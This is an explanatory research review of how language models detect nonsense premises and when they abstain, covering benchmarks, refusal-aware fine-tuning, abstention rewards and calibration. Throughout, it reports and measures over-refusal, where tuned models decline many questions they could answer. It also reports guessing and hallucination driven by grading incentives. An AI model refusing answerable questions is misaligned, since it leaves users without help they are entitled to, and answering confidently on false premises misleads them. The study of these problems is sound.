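Gostev read many of GPT-5.4's reasoning traces, the notes a model writes before it answers. The model often questioned the premise in one line and then spent 20 paragraphs trying to solve the problem anyway. Gostev guesses that developers train models so heavily to complete tasks that the models rarely learn when to stop.

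Orbis proposes that the grading is partly responsible. Graders check whether the answer outweighs the objection, so a longer reply can lose points even if the model noticed the problem. With reasoning, Claude's replies became 47 characters shorter on average, while other models' became 155 characters longer, which is only about 4% of a typical reply from those models. The correlation between the change in length and the change in score was −0.38, so length accounts for about 14% of the variation in score changes. Length may contribute, but most of the effect must have other causes.

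### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

Orbis mainly criticizes the test for measuring whether a chatbot objects clearly rather than whether it notices the nonsense. Under the grading instructions, a chatbot that treats the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers gets 0 points, the same as one that notices nothing.

One question was about the "fiduciary intensity" of each paragraph in a board resolution. Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this wasn't a standard legal term, but then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three graders gave the reply 0 points.

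To see how common such cases are, Orbis searched the 3,242 replies graded as accepted nonsense for phrases such as "not a real concept" and found them in 6%. The true share may be much higher. The same phrases appeared in only 33% of the replies graded as clear pushback, although the chatbots must have noticed a problem in almost all of those. Since the search missed about two thirds of these obvious cases, it probably also missed many of the less obvious ones.

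Counting these replies as partial challenges would hardly change the ranking, though. Anthropic's average would go from 1.35 to 1.36, OpenAI's from 0.77 to 0.78, and Google's from 0.63 to 0.68. Even if every reply that mentioned a metaphor or analogy also got a point, Anthropic would average 1.38 and OpenAI 0.86. The criticism therefore affects how to interpret the scores more than which company does best.

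Gostev does not seem to have replied directly to the critique, but in the talk he calls it "completely crazy" for a model to admit that a question may not make sense and then try to solve it anyway. He also writes in his published description of the test that models should avoid confidently continuing with invalid assumptions, so the grading matches the test's stated purpose. Orbis accepts this as a reasonable standard for safety. If a patient asks about a made-up medical concept and gets a detailed treatment plan, one sentence of doubt may not protect them.

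Both sides have a point, because "helping anyway" covers very different replies. The scoring system for "fiduciary intensity" gives the user a meaningless number. But if a manager asks about the viscosity of a sales pipeline, a chatbot could object to the wording and then suggest measuring how long deals stay at each stage. That reply would be more useful than a flat rejection, though it might still get a low score under the grading instructions.

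### False premises that supply a number

Chatbots may be less likely to challenge a premise when it gives them information they can use to calculate an answer. Madiraju (2026) tested this in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* by adding premises to school math problems. In one problem, a man called Jones has 14 items whose price isn't stated. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asked for the total in dollars, the model explained that the problem contained no financial information. When the question began by stating that Jones sells each item for $3, the model answered $42.

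Neither premise appears in the original problem, and only the price is useful. This table shows how often four open models said that the question couldn't be answered, with 150 questions of each type:

| Model | Useless premise | Usable premise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 85% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 67% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91% | 79% |

Answering $42 isn't really a mistake, because the user stated the price and a cooperative reader would accept it. Madiraju makes the same point and doesn't claim that the models failed a check they were asked to do. Accepting the price would be a more serious problem if it came from a faulty search result. In a related test based on written passages, models sometimes went further and attributed the made-up premise to the passage.

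The same thing could happen with new combinations, although this study didn't use any. The software question above mentions project ages and file sizes, which a model can use in calculations. If usable details make a model less likely to question a premise, it should miss nonsense more often in a question with specific numbers than in a vague question about the same concepts. Nobody seems to have tested this on new combinations.

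Madiraju also tried telling the smallest Gemma model to label each question "ANSWER", "ASK" or "REJECT" before replying. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 61% to 39%, and it correctly rejected only 5% of contradictory questions, down from 30%. Madiraju could detect the drop in accuracy on ordinary questions only because the test included questions with good answers. This was one prompt on one small model, so other prompts might work better.

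### A fair test needs new questions that make sense

BullshitBench contains no sensible questions, so a chatbot that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Suppose two chatbots each push back on 91 of its 100 questions. Given another 100 questions that are odd but sensible, one might object to 5 and the other to 60. Their specificity would be 95% and 40%, a difference that BullshitBench doesn't measure.

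Models may well be too quick to judge sentences as nonsense. Olsen and Padó also had two small models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, rate the 200 strange sentences they showed to people. People's ratings were spread almost evenly over the seven-point scale, but Llama's most common rating was 1, the lowest, and Phi's was 2. Yet the same models wrote the contexts that helped people make sense of many of the sentences.

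The comparison isn't quite fair, because people saw sentences both with and without a context, which may have encouraged them to imagine a context when none was given. Rating a sentence also differs from answering a question. Still, the comparison suggests that a model can fail to recognize that an odd combination makes sense, even when it can explain one.

The design closest to a fair test comes from research on short phrases. Olsen and Padó describe a proposal by Vecchi and colleagues to test whether a model can separate acceptable phrases from meaningless ones, such as "residential steak", when none of the phrases occur in a collection of text. Because all the phrases are new, a model can't succeed by detecting newness. No published test seems to do this with the questions people ask chatbots. Du and Hu used matched pairs, but mostly of textbook operations.

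A set of matched questions could use one sentence with two blanks: "How does our violin workshop's location on a mountaintop affect the ___ of its ___?" The blanks could be filled in four ways:

| | Glue | Lease |
|---|---|---|
| **Boiling point** | Makes sense | Invalid |
| **Notice period** | Invalid | Makes sense |

Water-based glue will boil at a lower temperature on a mountain, because water does. The notice period of the lease depends on the contract and local law, not on altitude. A lease has no boiling point, and glue has no notice period. Probably nobody has written about any of these four combinations, but a researcher would need to search a large collection of text to check.

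Every word appears in one sensible question and one invalid one, so a chatbot can't do well by reacting to particular words. The questions are also about equally long and odd. If a chatbot answers both sensible questions and challenges both invalid ones in hundreds of such sets, it is probably responding to whether the concepts fit together.

A complete test would also include undetermined combinations, such as the question about the two drugs. Before using any questions, the researchers should ask several people with relevant knowledge to classify each one, and drop those the people classify differently. They might disagree about the question on indentation and variable names.

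## Training models to refuse a combination but not its parts

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to decline questions about rivers in London but still answer questions about other rivers and other aspects of London. A company might want a rule like this when two subjects are sensitive only in combination, or when its model answers questions about each subject well but often makes mistakes about how they are connected.

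Refusing one named combination should be easier than detecting new ones, because even an additive score can single out one pair. If "rivers" and "London" each add 1 and everything else adds 0, a question about rivers in London scores 2 and other questions score at most 1, so a cutoff of 1.5 separates them. In practice, models that learn to refuse one combination also refuse many questions about similar ones.

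### The SELECT benchmark

Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024) measured this problem in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, using a benchmark called SELECT. They took 394 single concepts, such as rivers, from YAGO, a database that sorts concepts into broader and narrower ones. They used 12 templates to join concepts into 156 combinations, such as "dumping plastics in rivers" and "food culture in Delhi". They chose harmless subjects so that the models' earlier safety training would not affect the results.

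GPT-4o wrote the test questions, 30 for each single concept and 20 for each combination. The researchers blocked one subject at a time and calculated three rates:

- *Abstention rate*: the share of questions about the blocked subject that the model refuses.
- *Generalization*: the share of questions about narrower versions of that subject that it refuses.
- *Specificity*: the share of questions about broader or neighboring subjects that it answers.

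If the blocked combination is "books about sportspeople", for example, the model should also refuse questions about novels about sportspeople. It should still answer questions about books about people in general, or about creative people.

The researchers compared five methods. Two were prompts, one with only an instruction and one that added six worked examples with reasoning. The third was *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. They found a direction in that activity that separates questions about the blocked subject from other questions. When the activity produced by a new question was close enough to that direction, they added a second direction that makes the model refuse.

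The fourth method was supervised fine-tuning on 1,920 example responses, with five normal answers for every refusal. The last method added *preference optimization*, which trains a model to favor the better of two responses. The researchers tried the prompts on six models and the other methods on the four whose internals they could access.

This table shows the average results across models, as percentages:

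| Method | Generalization, single concepts | Specificity, single concepts | Generalization, combinations | Specificity, combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 51 | 85 | 59 | 70 |
| Instruction with examples | 73 | 75 | 74 | 60 |
| Activation steering | 61 | 86 | 73 | 64 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79 | 69 | 90 | 48 |
| Fine-tuning plus preferences | 46 | 85 | 60 | 69 |

The models refused blocked combinations nearly as often as blocked single concepts, with an abstention rate 3.4 percentage points lower on average. But specificity was 5 to 29 points lower for combinations, with every method and every model.

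Vasisht and colleagues judged how well each method balanced generalization and specificity by calculating the gap between the two for each model and averaging the gaps. Supervised fine-tuning had the smallest average gap on single concepts, at 10 points, but the largest on combinations, at 43, because its specificity fell to 47.7% while its generalization rose. Steering had the smallest average gap on combinations, at 10 points.

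But a small gap isn't necessarily good. A model that refused half of all questions at random would score 50% on both measures and have no gap. Averaging the two measures instead gives 69% for supervised fine-tuning on combinations and 68% for steering. So fine-tuning was about as good as steering at distinguishing blocked combinations from their neighbors, but it made the models refuse more of both.

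Suppose a blocked combination has five broader or neighboring combinations, and users ask 20 questions about each of the six. At the average rates, a fine-tuned model would correctly refuse 17 of the 20 questions about the blocked combination and wrongly refuse 52 of the other 100. With steering, the numbers would be 18 and 36. If specificity were as high as for single concepts, fine-tuning would cause only 31 wrong refusals. The true numbers may be a little lower, because the software that detected refusals had a false-positive rate of 8.8% when checked against human labels.

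The combinations may have been harder because they share so many words with their neighbors. "Books about sportspeople" and "books about creative people" look more alike than "rivers" and "oceans" do. Narrowness may also explain the difficulty, since combinations tend to be narrow subjects and specificity was lower for narrow single concepts too. The results don't separate these explanations.

It also doesn't measure whether models still answer questions about the parts. The researchers write that a model blocked from discussing water bodies in England should still discuss England in general. But they calculated specificity for combinations using only other combinations, so a model could refuse every question about England without lowering its score.

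The task did not test whether models could recognize a combination as new. The researchers named each combination in advance, and many, such as books about people, must be common in training text. For single concepts, the success of most of the methods was only weakly related to how often the concept appeared in a large public collection of text. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might follow a narrow instruction better.

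Later work suggests that training on examples from both sides of the boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer can help. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes training the open model Qwen3 8B to refuse some requests about political persuasion while still answering legitimate ones. Adding pairs of examples near the boundary made the model less likely to refuse legitimate requests, but also slightly less likely to refuse the requests it should have refused. *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies a similar approach to steering models that process images. Its training includes a term that keeps the model's internal activity nearly unchanged on questions the model should answer.

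### Learning to decline from the model's own mistakes

Nobody can list every undetermined combination in advance, so developers can't block them one by one. *Refusal-aware fine-tuning* avoids the need for a list by using a model's own mistakes to decide what it should decline. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced a well-known version in *R-Tuning*, which works in three steps:

1. The model answers a large set of questions that have known answers.
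2. The researchers label each question "certain" if the model got it right and "uncertain" if it got it wrong.
3. They fine-tune the model to add "I am sure" after answers to the first group and "I am unsure" after answers to the second.

In a variant, the training examples replace the answer to an uncertain question with a phrase such as "It is not known."

One of their tests uses questions that contradict common sense, such as why mice can catch cats, which resemble invalid combinations. The three models they tuned, early Llama-type models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters, declined 87% to 97% of these questions. Before tuning, they declined only 9% to 24%, even with a prompt that allowed refusal. The tuned models also declined at least 96% of questions about made-up concepts.

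But these tests included no answerable questions, so they couldn't reveal over-refusal. Other results in the same paper suggest that it was a real problem. The researchers tested the variant on simple facts, some from the subject areas used in training and some from other areas. These are the results for the model with seven billion parameters:

| | Trained subject areas | Other subject areas |
|---|---|---|
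| Right answers before tuning, share of all questions | 38% | 34% |
| Questions attempted after tuning | 44% | 28% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 86% | 70% |
| Right answers after tuning, share of all questions | 38% | 20% |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it. The model gave as many right answers as before in the trained areas, but more than 40% fewer in the others. There might be a similar drop for new combinations if they differ from the training questions, although these categories were not designed to test that.

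### Why models learn to decline too much

In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) identified two causes of over-refusal. The first is that similar questions can get opposite labels. If a model knows the capital of one small country but not of its neighbor, it is trained to answer one question and to say "I don't know" to a nearly identical one. It may then decline both.

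The second cause is that training changes which questions a model can answer, while the labels stay the same. After being fine-tuned on questions it already knew, Llama 3 8B assigned a higher probability to the right answer for 69% of the exam questions it had been weak on. By the end of training, a model may therefore be able to answer a question that was labeled "I don't know" at the start.

Their method, CRaFT, removes some of these conflicting examples. It checks how consistent a model's answers are as well as whether they are right. It also trains a trial copy of the model first, then discards the "I don't know" examples that the copy got better at.

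They graded the results with a score that simplifies to

Score = correct − wrong × (correct before tuning / wrong before tuning)

where each quantity is a percentage of all questions. A model that declined questions at random would score 0. Before tuning, Llama 3 answered 66.8% of the exam questions correctly and 33.1% incorrectly, so the score treats avoiding one error as worth about two correct answers.

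| Llama 3 8B, exam questions | Correct | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0 |
| Labels based only on correctness | 63.9% | 21.6% | 20.4 |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 34.0 |

In seven of eight comparisons, across two models and four sets of questions, CRaFT scored higher than training on labels based only on correctness, but gave fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. In the eighth, it gave more of both. CRaFT may be better at choosing which questions to decline, but it usually declines more of them, so describing it simply as a cure for over-refusal is misleading.

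### Newer versions

*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) selects training examples by their gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's parameters. It keeps the "I don't know" examples that should do the most to make the model decline questions it can't answer, and gives less weight to those that would also make it decline questions it can answer.

The two effects are hard to separate. Their correlation across examples was 0.886, so the examples that best teach a model to decline also tend to cause the most over-refusal. The researchers conclude that their method can reduce over-refusal but not eliminate it. On a set of real Google searches that differed from the training questions, their tuned Llama 3 model scored −4.4 on the scale above, slightly worse than declining at random. The simplest method did much worse, scoring −25.6.

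*Purging the Gray Zone* uses a probe to remove ambiguous examples. The probe draws a dividing line between known and unknown questions in the model's internal activity, and measures how far each question is from the line:

Distance = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖

Here x is the model's internal vector for the question, and w and b define the line. The fine-tuning data includes only the quarter of questions farthest from the line. In the version that uses only the question, this raised an overall score for answering and declining by 0.5 to 5.3 points out of 100 compared with R-Tuning.

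These gains are modest, and the method might not suit new combinations. The probe may score a question that joins two familiar concepts as partly known and partly unknown. If so, the question would fall near the line between known and unknown, and the filter would remove the kind of example a model most needs to learn from.

Tuned models still over-refuse considerably in recent tests. *DeclineCraft* (2026) reports results for two Trust-Align models, which developers had fine-tuned to abstain more reliably, on a test where models can use both retrieved documents and their own memory. After tuning, the smaller model correctly abstained on 89.3% of the questions it should have declined, up from 35.7%. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its overall accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The larger model had similar results. Both models were about as accurate as before on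 the questions they attempted, so most of the lost accuracy came from declining too often.

Abstention learned through fine-tuning also doesn't transfer well to different kinds of questions. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) found this for models trained on questions whose answers change over time. *KARL* (2026) makes the same criticism of supervised methods in general and uses reinforcement learning instead.

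### Would it work on new combinations?

Tests of refusal-aware fine-tuning mostly use trivia, exam questions and search queries, without checking whether these combine concepts in new ways. R-Tuning's training data included questions that need information from more than one document, but the prompts included those documents.

*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) comes closer to the problem by training a small Qwen model to abstain when the prompt lacks some of the evidence for a multi-step question, and to answer when the evidence is complete. A model that learned this might recognize that it has facts about each of two drugs but nothing that connects them. However, detecting a missing passage in a prompt is different from detecting a gap in what the model learned during training.

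For answerable combinations, the labels depend heavily on whether the model can reason before answering. GPT-4o, for example, failed most of Yang, Kassner and colleagues' two-hop questions when it had to answer immediately, but not when it could write out its steps. If researchers labeled 100 of those questions from its immediate answers, about 92 would get "I don't know", although the model could work out at least 85 of them. Training on these labels would teach the model to decline new combinations it should answer. Letting it write out its steps during labeling would prevent most of these errors.

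R-Tuning needs questions with known answers, and questions about undetermined combinations have none, so researchers would have to add them by hand. If they added questions about unstudied pairs of drugs, for example, they would also need similar questions about well-studied pairs. Otherwise, the model might learn to decline every question that mentions two drugs.

Cheang and colleagues provide another reason for caution. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors, meaning wrong answers that didn't depend much on the subject of the question. They then tested it on 200 new questions of each type:

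| Type of question | Declined |
|---|---|
| Had led to an unassociated error | 82% |
| Had led to an associated error | 28% |
| Answered correctly before tuning | 29.5% |

The model was about as likely to decline a question it had answered correctly as one where a strong association had misled it. When trained on errors caused by such associations instead, it declined only 33% of them. If new combinations often lead models to follow a familiar association, fine-tuning may not teach models to decline those questions without also making them decline many they can answer.

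### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

Instead of training a model to decline a question, a developer could teach it the missing fact, but fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it less accurate about facts it already knows. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, mainly with a small Qwen model. They invented people and gave each one a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They first taught the model the facts about some of these people, so they knew which facts would be new to it later.

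They then fine-tuned it on questions about all four kinds of fact. In some versions, every example of one kind, such as the subject of study, was about people who had not appeared in its earlier training. They tested it on people who had appeared in that training but not in the fine-tuning questions. When fine-tuned this way, the model was less than half as accurate on that kind of fact as when it was fine-tuned only on facts it had already learned. It was also less accurate on the other kinds of fact and on questions about real people and things.

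The loss of accuracy depended less on the number of new facts than on whether the model was also trained on known facts of the same kind. Accuracy declined slowly at first when the researchers replaced only some of the known examples with new ones, but even a few new facts caused a sharp drop when they also removed the remaining known examples of that kind.

The researchers traced the errors partly to attention. After learning new facts, the model attended less to the person's name in a question and relied more on the surrounding words. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of its attention to the name and reduced the errors.

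The main version of R-Tuning still teaches the model new facts. When the model gets a question wrong, it is trained on the correct answer followed by "I am unsure", and it isn't clear whether the added phrase prevents the damage described above. The variant that replaces the answer avoids this risk, but the model then learns no new facts from the training.

Dang and colleagues also found that the errors spread mainly between questions with similar wording, even when their meanings differed. A question about two drugs together shares many words with questions about either drug alone. Teaching a model facts about new combinations could therefore make it less reliable about the parts, unless the training also includes questions it can already answer about the parts.

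## Rewarding abstention and counting unneeded refusals

Refusal-aware fine-tuning trains a model on fixed examples of when to decline. A reward can instead make the decision depend on how likely the model is to be right. The reward approach suits new combinations better because many of them are answerable.

### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs k points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

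p − k(1 − p) = (1 + k)p − k

This is above 0, the score for abstaining, only when

p > k / (1 + k)

The threshold is 1/2 if the penalty for an error is 1 point, 3/4 if it is 3 and 9/10 if it is 9. With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so any guess that might be right scores higher on average than abstaining. A model that has no idea when someone was born has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing the birthday, so its average score is slightly higher if it guesses than if it says "I don't know".

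Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this incentive helps explain why hallucinations survive the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. They prove that if graders mark every response right or wrong, and count "I don't know" as wrong, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined work this way. The tenth gives partial credit, but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

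Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error, which is the formula above solved for k. (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) They want existing benchmarks to adopt this, because a model that does well on a separate hallucination test can still score lower on every other benchmark than a model that guesses. The argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show how much hallucination better scoring would remove. Three outcomes are also too few for many undetermined combinations, where the best response is a partial answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the categories are incomplete.

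### A worked count

Suppose users ask a chatbot 1,000 questions, 200 of which combine familiar concepts in new ways. Without a filter, the chatbot would answer 150 of those 200 correctly and 50 incorrectly. A filter flags 90% of each group and no familiar questions, and the chatbot abstains whenever a question is flagged. The filter prevents 45 wrong answers, but it also prevents 135 correct ones.

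The chatbot would answer 135 of the 180 flagged questions correctly, so three out of four refusals are unneeded. Refusing all 180 raises the score only if the penalty for an error is more than 3 points. A better detector of new combinations wouldn't change this ratio. If it caught all 200, it would prevent 50 errors and cause 150 unneeded refusals.

Some common grading methods would hide the problem. If the other 800 questions are all answerable, the chatbot still answers 815 of 950 answerable questions, so its specificity is 86% overall but 10% on new combinations. A test with no sensible questions, such as BullshitBench, would count the 45 successes but none of the 135 unneeded refusals.

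Now suppose the chatbot estimates its chance of being right on each of the 200 new combinations, and the estimates are accurate:

| Estimated chance | Questions | Would be right | Would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 114 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| 0.20 | 40 | 8 | 32 |

With a threshold of 0.75, the chatbot refuses the 80 questions in the last two rows. It stops 44 errors, one fewer than the newness filter, and makes 36 unneeded refusals instead of 135. With a threshold of 0.5, it stops 32 errors and makes only 8 unneeded refusals. These are the total scores on the 200 questions when the threshold matches the penalty:

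| Penalty for an error | Answer everything | Newness filter | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 124 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| 9 | −300 | −30 | 60 |

The chatbot could apply the same rule to the 800 familiar questions. It would probably refuse some it could answer, but it would also prevent errors that a newness filter would miss.

All this depends on accurate confidence estimates. If a strong association leads the model to rate its wrong answers at 0.95, the threshold won't filter them out. A model's ordinary wording is a poor substitute for an estimate. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge, and that the strength of an answer's wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56.

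### Rewarding "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. *TIAR* (2026) points out that, for every question, these rewards favor answering over abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above 1/2.

The training method, GRPO, samples several responses to each question and favors those that score above the group's average. If the model doesn't know the answer, a group might contain only errors and abstentions. A right-or-wrong reward gives them all −1, so the model learns nothing from the group. With TruthRL's reward, the abstentions score higher and become more likely.

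This table compares the two rewards for Llama 3.1 8B when it had to answer from memory. The figures are percentages of all questions:

| Test | Right-or-wrong reward: right | Right-or-wrong reward: wrong | TruthRL: right | TruthRL: wrong | TruthRL: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 43 | 57 | 39 | 16 | 45 |
| Natural Questions | 47 | 53 | 44 | 31 | 25 |
| HotpotQA | 40 | 60 | 33 | 19 | 48 |
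| MuSiQue | 16 | 84 | 8 | 16 | 76 |

The models were trained only on CRAG, a collection of factual questions. HotpotQA and MuSiQue ask questions that require several facts, so they come closest to testing answerable combinations. On MuSiQue, TruthRL prevented most of the errors but also lost half of the right answers. Only about a third of the answers it gave were right, which is below the 50% threshold in its own reward, so it was still answering many questions it should have declined.

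Wei and colleagues conclude that the model abstains because it recognizes the limits of its knowledge. Part of their evidence comes from a set of hard questions, on which the model abstained 84.5% of the time and was otherwise wrong. But they chose questions that almost no method answered correctly, so this set can't reveal unneeded refusals.

Wei and colleagues' test on grade-school math is more informative. Before training, the model got 83% of the problems right. After TruthRL training, it got 85% right and declined only 3%, whereas after their version of R-Tuning it declined 91%. On questions such as "Which is larger, A or B?", TruthRL raised right answers from about 50% to 69% and cut errors from 40% to 17%. Such comparisons are often combinations that a model can answer, although Wei and colleagues did not check whether the two things ever appeared together in the training text.

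Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, counted how many of TruthRL's refusals were justified. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, an average of 84% of refusals were for questions the original model had got wrong, and the other 16% were for questions it had got right. The true share of unneeded refusals could be higher, because training also taught the models to answer some questions they had originally got wrong.

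An outside filter based on semantic entropy chose which questions to refuse as well as TruthRL did. When the researchers set it to answer as many questions as TruthRL, 85% of its refusals were justified. TruthRL still made fewer errors, but mainly because it had become better at answering. The researchers therefore trained models for accuracy alone and added a probe to decide which answers to withhold. At matching answer rates, this combination made fewer errors than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its average advantage was 1.5 percentage points.

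An outside filter is also easier to adjust after training than a model trained with TruthRL. In theory, raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the confidence threshold for answering from 25% to 75%. But in eight of nine settings, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards that Zhang and colleagues tried.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

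Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence, q, along with each answer. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

Reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer costs 0.81 points at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.01 at 0.1. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

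p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, while claiming certainty gives 0.40. When q equals p, the expected reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

This reward can be derived from the threshold formula. Suppose that for each threshold t, a right answer scores 1 − t, an error scores −t, and the model answers whenever q is above t. Adding up the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one. The RLCR reward is exactly twice these totals, so training for accurate confidence amounts to training for every threshold at once. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives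 some thresholds more weight and proves that a model still can't gain by misstating its confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model on HotpotQA questions with passages in the prompt, and removed one or both of the key passages from two thirds of the examples. They measured *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

| | HotpotQA, right-or-wrong reward | HotpotQA, RLCR | Six other tests, right-or-wrong reward | Six other tests, RLCR |
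|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC for right vs. wrong | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

RLCR barely changed accuracy, but it doesn't make the model refuse anything, so how many questions the model refuses depends on the cutoff a developer applies afterward. On unfamiliar tests, the typical gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy could cause many unneeded refusals. If the model's confidence is 0.70 on a large group of questions that it has a 0.91 chance of getting right, a cutoff of 0.75 would make it refuse them all.

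### Letting the user set the threshold

A user asking about two drugs may want a higher threshold than one asking about a cello. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that puts the threshold and the matching penalty in the prompt, much as Kalai and colleagues suggest for benchmarks. He, He and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, but the model abstained about equally often at every threshold.

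They traced the failure to a step in GRPO that divides each group's scores by their spread. Suppose a group contains two abstentions, which score 0, and two errors. At a threshold of 0.5, the errors score −1, so the average is −0.5 and the spread is 0.5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread gives +1 for abstaining and −1 for an error. At a threshold of 0.9, the errors score −9, the average is −4.5 and the spread is 4.5, so the adjusted scores are again +1 and −1 and the larger penalty has no effect. Most groups contained only one or two different scores, so training did little to make the model treat the thresholds differently.

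He and colleagues removed the division. They gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds to stop the largest penalties from dominating training. Answering still has a higher expected reward than abstaining in the same cases, because the scaling multiplies every reward at a given threshold by the same factor.

Raising the accuracy requested of a small Qwen3 model from 10% to 90% increased abstention from about 19% to 49% across eight tests. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, nine points below the highest target. For every 100 questions, the model gave about 16 fewer wrong answers and 14 fewer right ones. It lost fewer right answers for each error avoided in the early stages of this increase. On competition math, it first dropped many wrong answers while keeping nearly all of its right ones.

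It did badly on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, where its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 38 points, compared with 39 for ordinary reward training. This suggests it would also do badly on undetermined combinations, where the model also lacks the fact it needs. He and colleagues trained on math and the altered HotpotQA questions, so they didn't test such combinations directly.

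Other work from 2026 tries to prevent rewards from causing too much abstention. *KARL* reports that with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1, a model can start abstaining heavily early in training and never recover. When all the sampled responses to a question are abstentions, they score the same, so the model has nothing to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this collapse mathematically and proposes a fix similar to RLCR.

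TIAR bases the reward for abstaining on how often the model gets the question right. Abstaining earns +1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, lowers the reward for abstaining when the model refuses more often than its estimated ability justifies.

*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) targets unneeded refusals most directly. It pools answers to many questions, sorts them by confidence, and finds the cutoff that accepts as many answers as possible while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit. It then rewards right answers above the cutoff and wrong answers below it. A model does well only if it avoids errors without withholding many right answers.

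### Reasoning training can weaken abstention

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards only correct answers, which creates the incentive to guess described above. Kirichenko and colleagues found signs of this with AbstentionBench, which covers 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. On average, two reasoning models abstained on 24% fewer of the questions that called for it than the chat models they came from, and they did worse even in math and science.

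In one family of models tested after each stage of training, abstention mostly improved during the earlier stages but fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Letting a reasoning model write up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 made it more accurate, but abstention either failed to improve or got worse. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

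All 20 models date from 2025 or earlier, but the problem persists. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that seven reasoning models also tended to abstain less reliably than their ordinary counterparts. They reasoned at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. As the title indicates, rewarding shorter reasoning improved abstention.

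Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured refusals before and after reward training on math. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterward. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for example by deleting a number the solver needs, and rewarded the model for declining those:

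| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Ordinary reward training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Declined, unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Declined, unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Correct, grade-school math | 90% | 85% |
| Correct, MATH-500 | 72% | 72% |
| Correct, 2023 math competitions | 57% | 50% |

Some of the lost accuracy may come from bad training examples, since the researchers found that about 13% of the altered problems were not properly unanswerable.

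The 99% may partly reflect over-refusal rather than transfer from math to facts, because the researchers tested no answerable factual questions. The factual questions come from SelfAware, which also includes 2,337 similar questions that have answers. *Abstain-R1* (2026), another method that rewards abstention, also reports only refusals of the unanswerable ones.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that training on problems with missing premises did not hurt performance on hard math. The share of problems that a Qwen3 model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 86.4% to 86.9%. However, a model that declined a problem seven times and solved it once would still get full credit, so this measure could hide many unneeded refusals.

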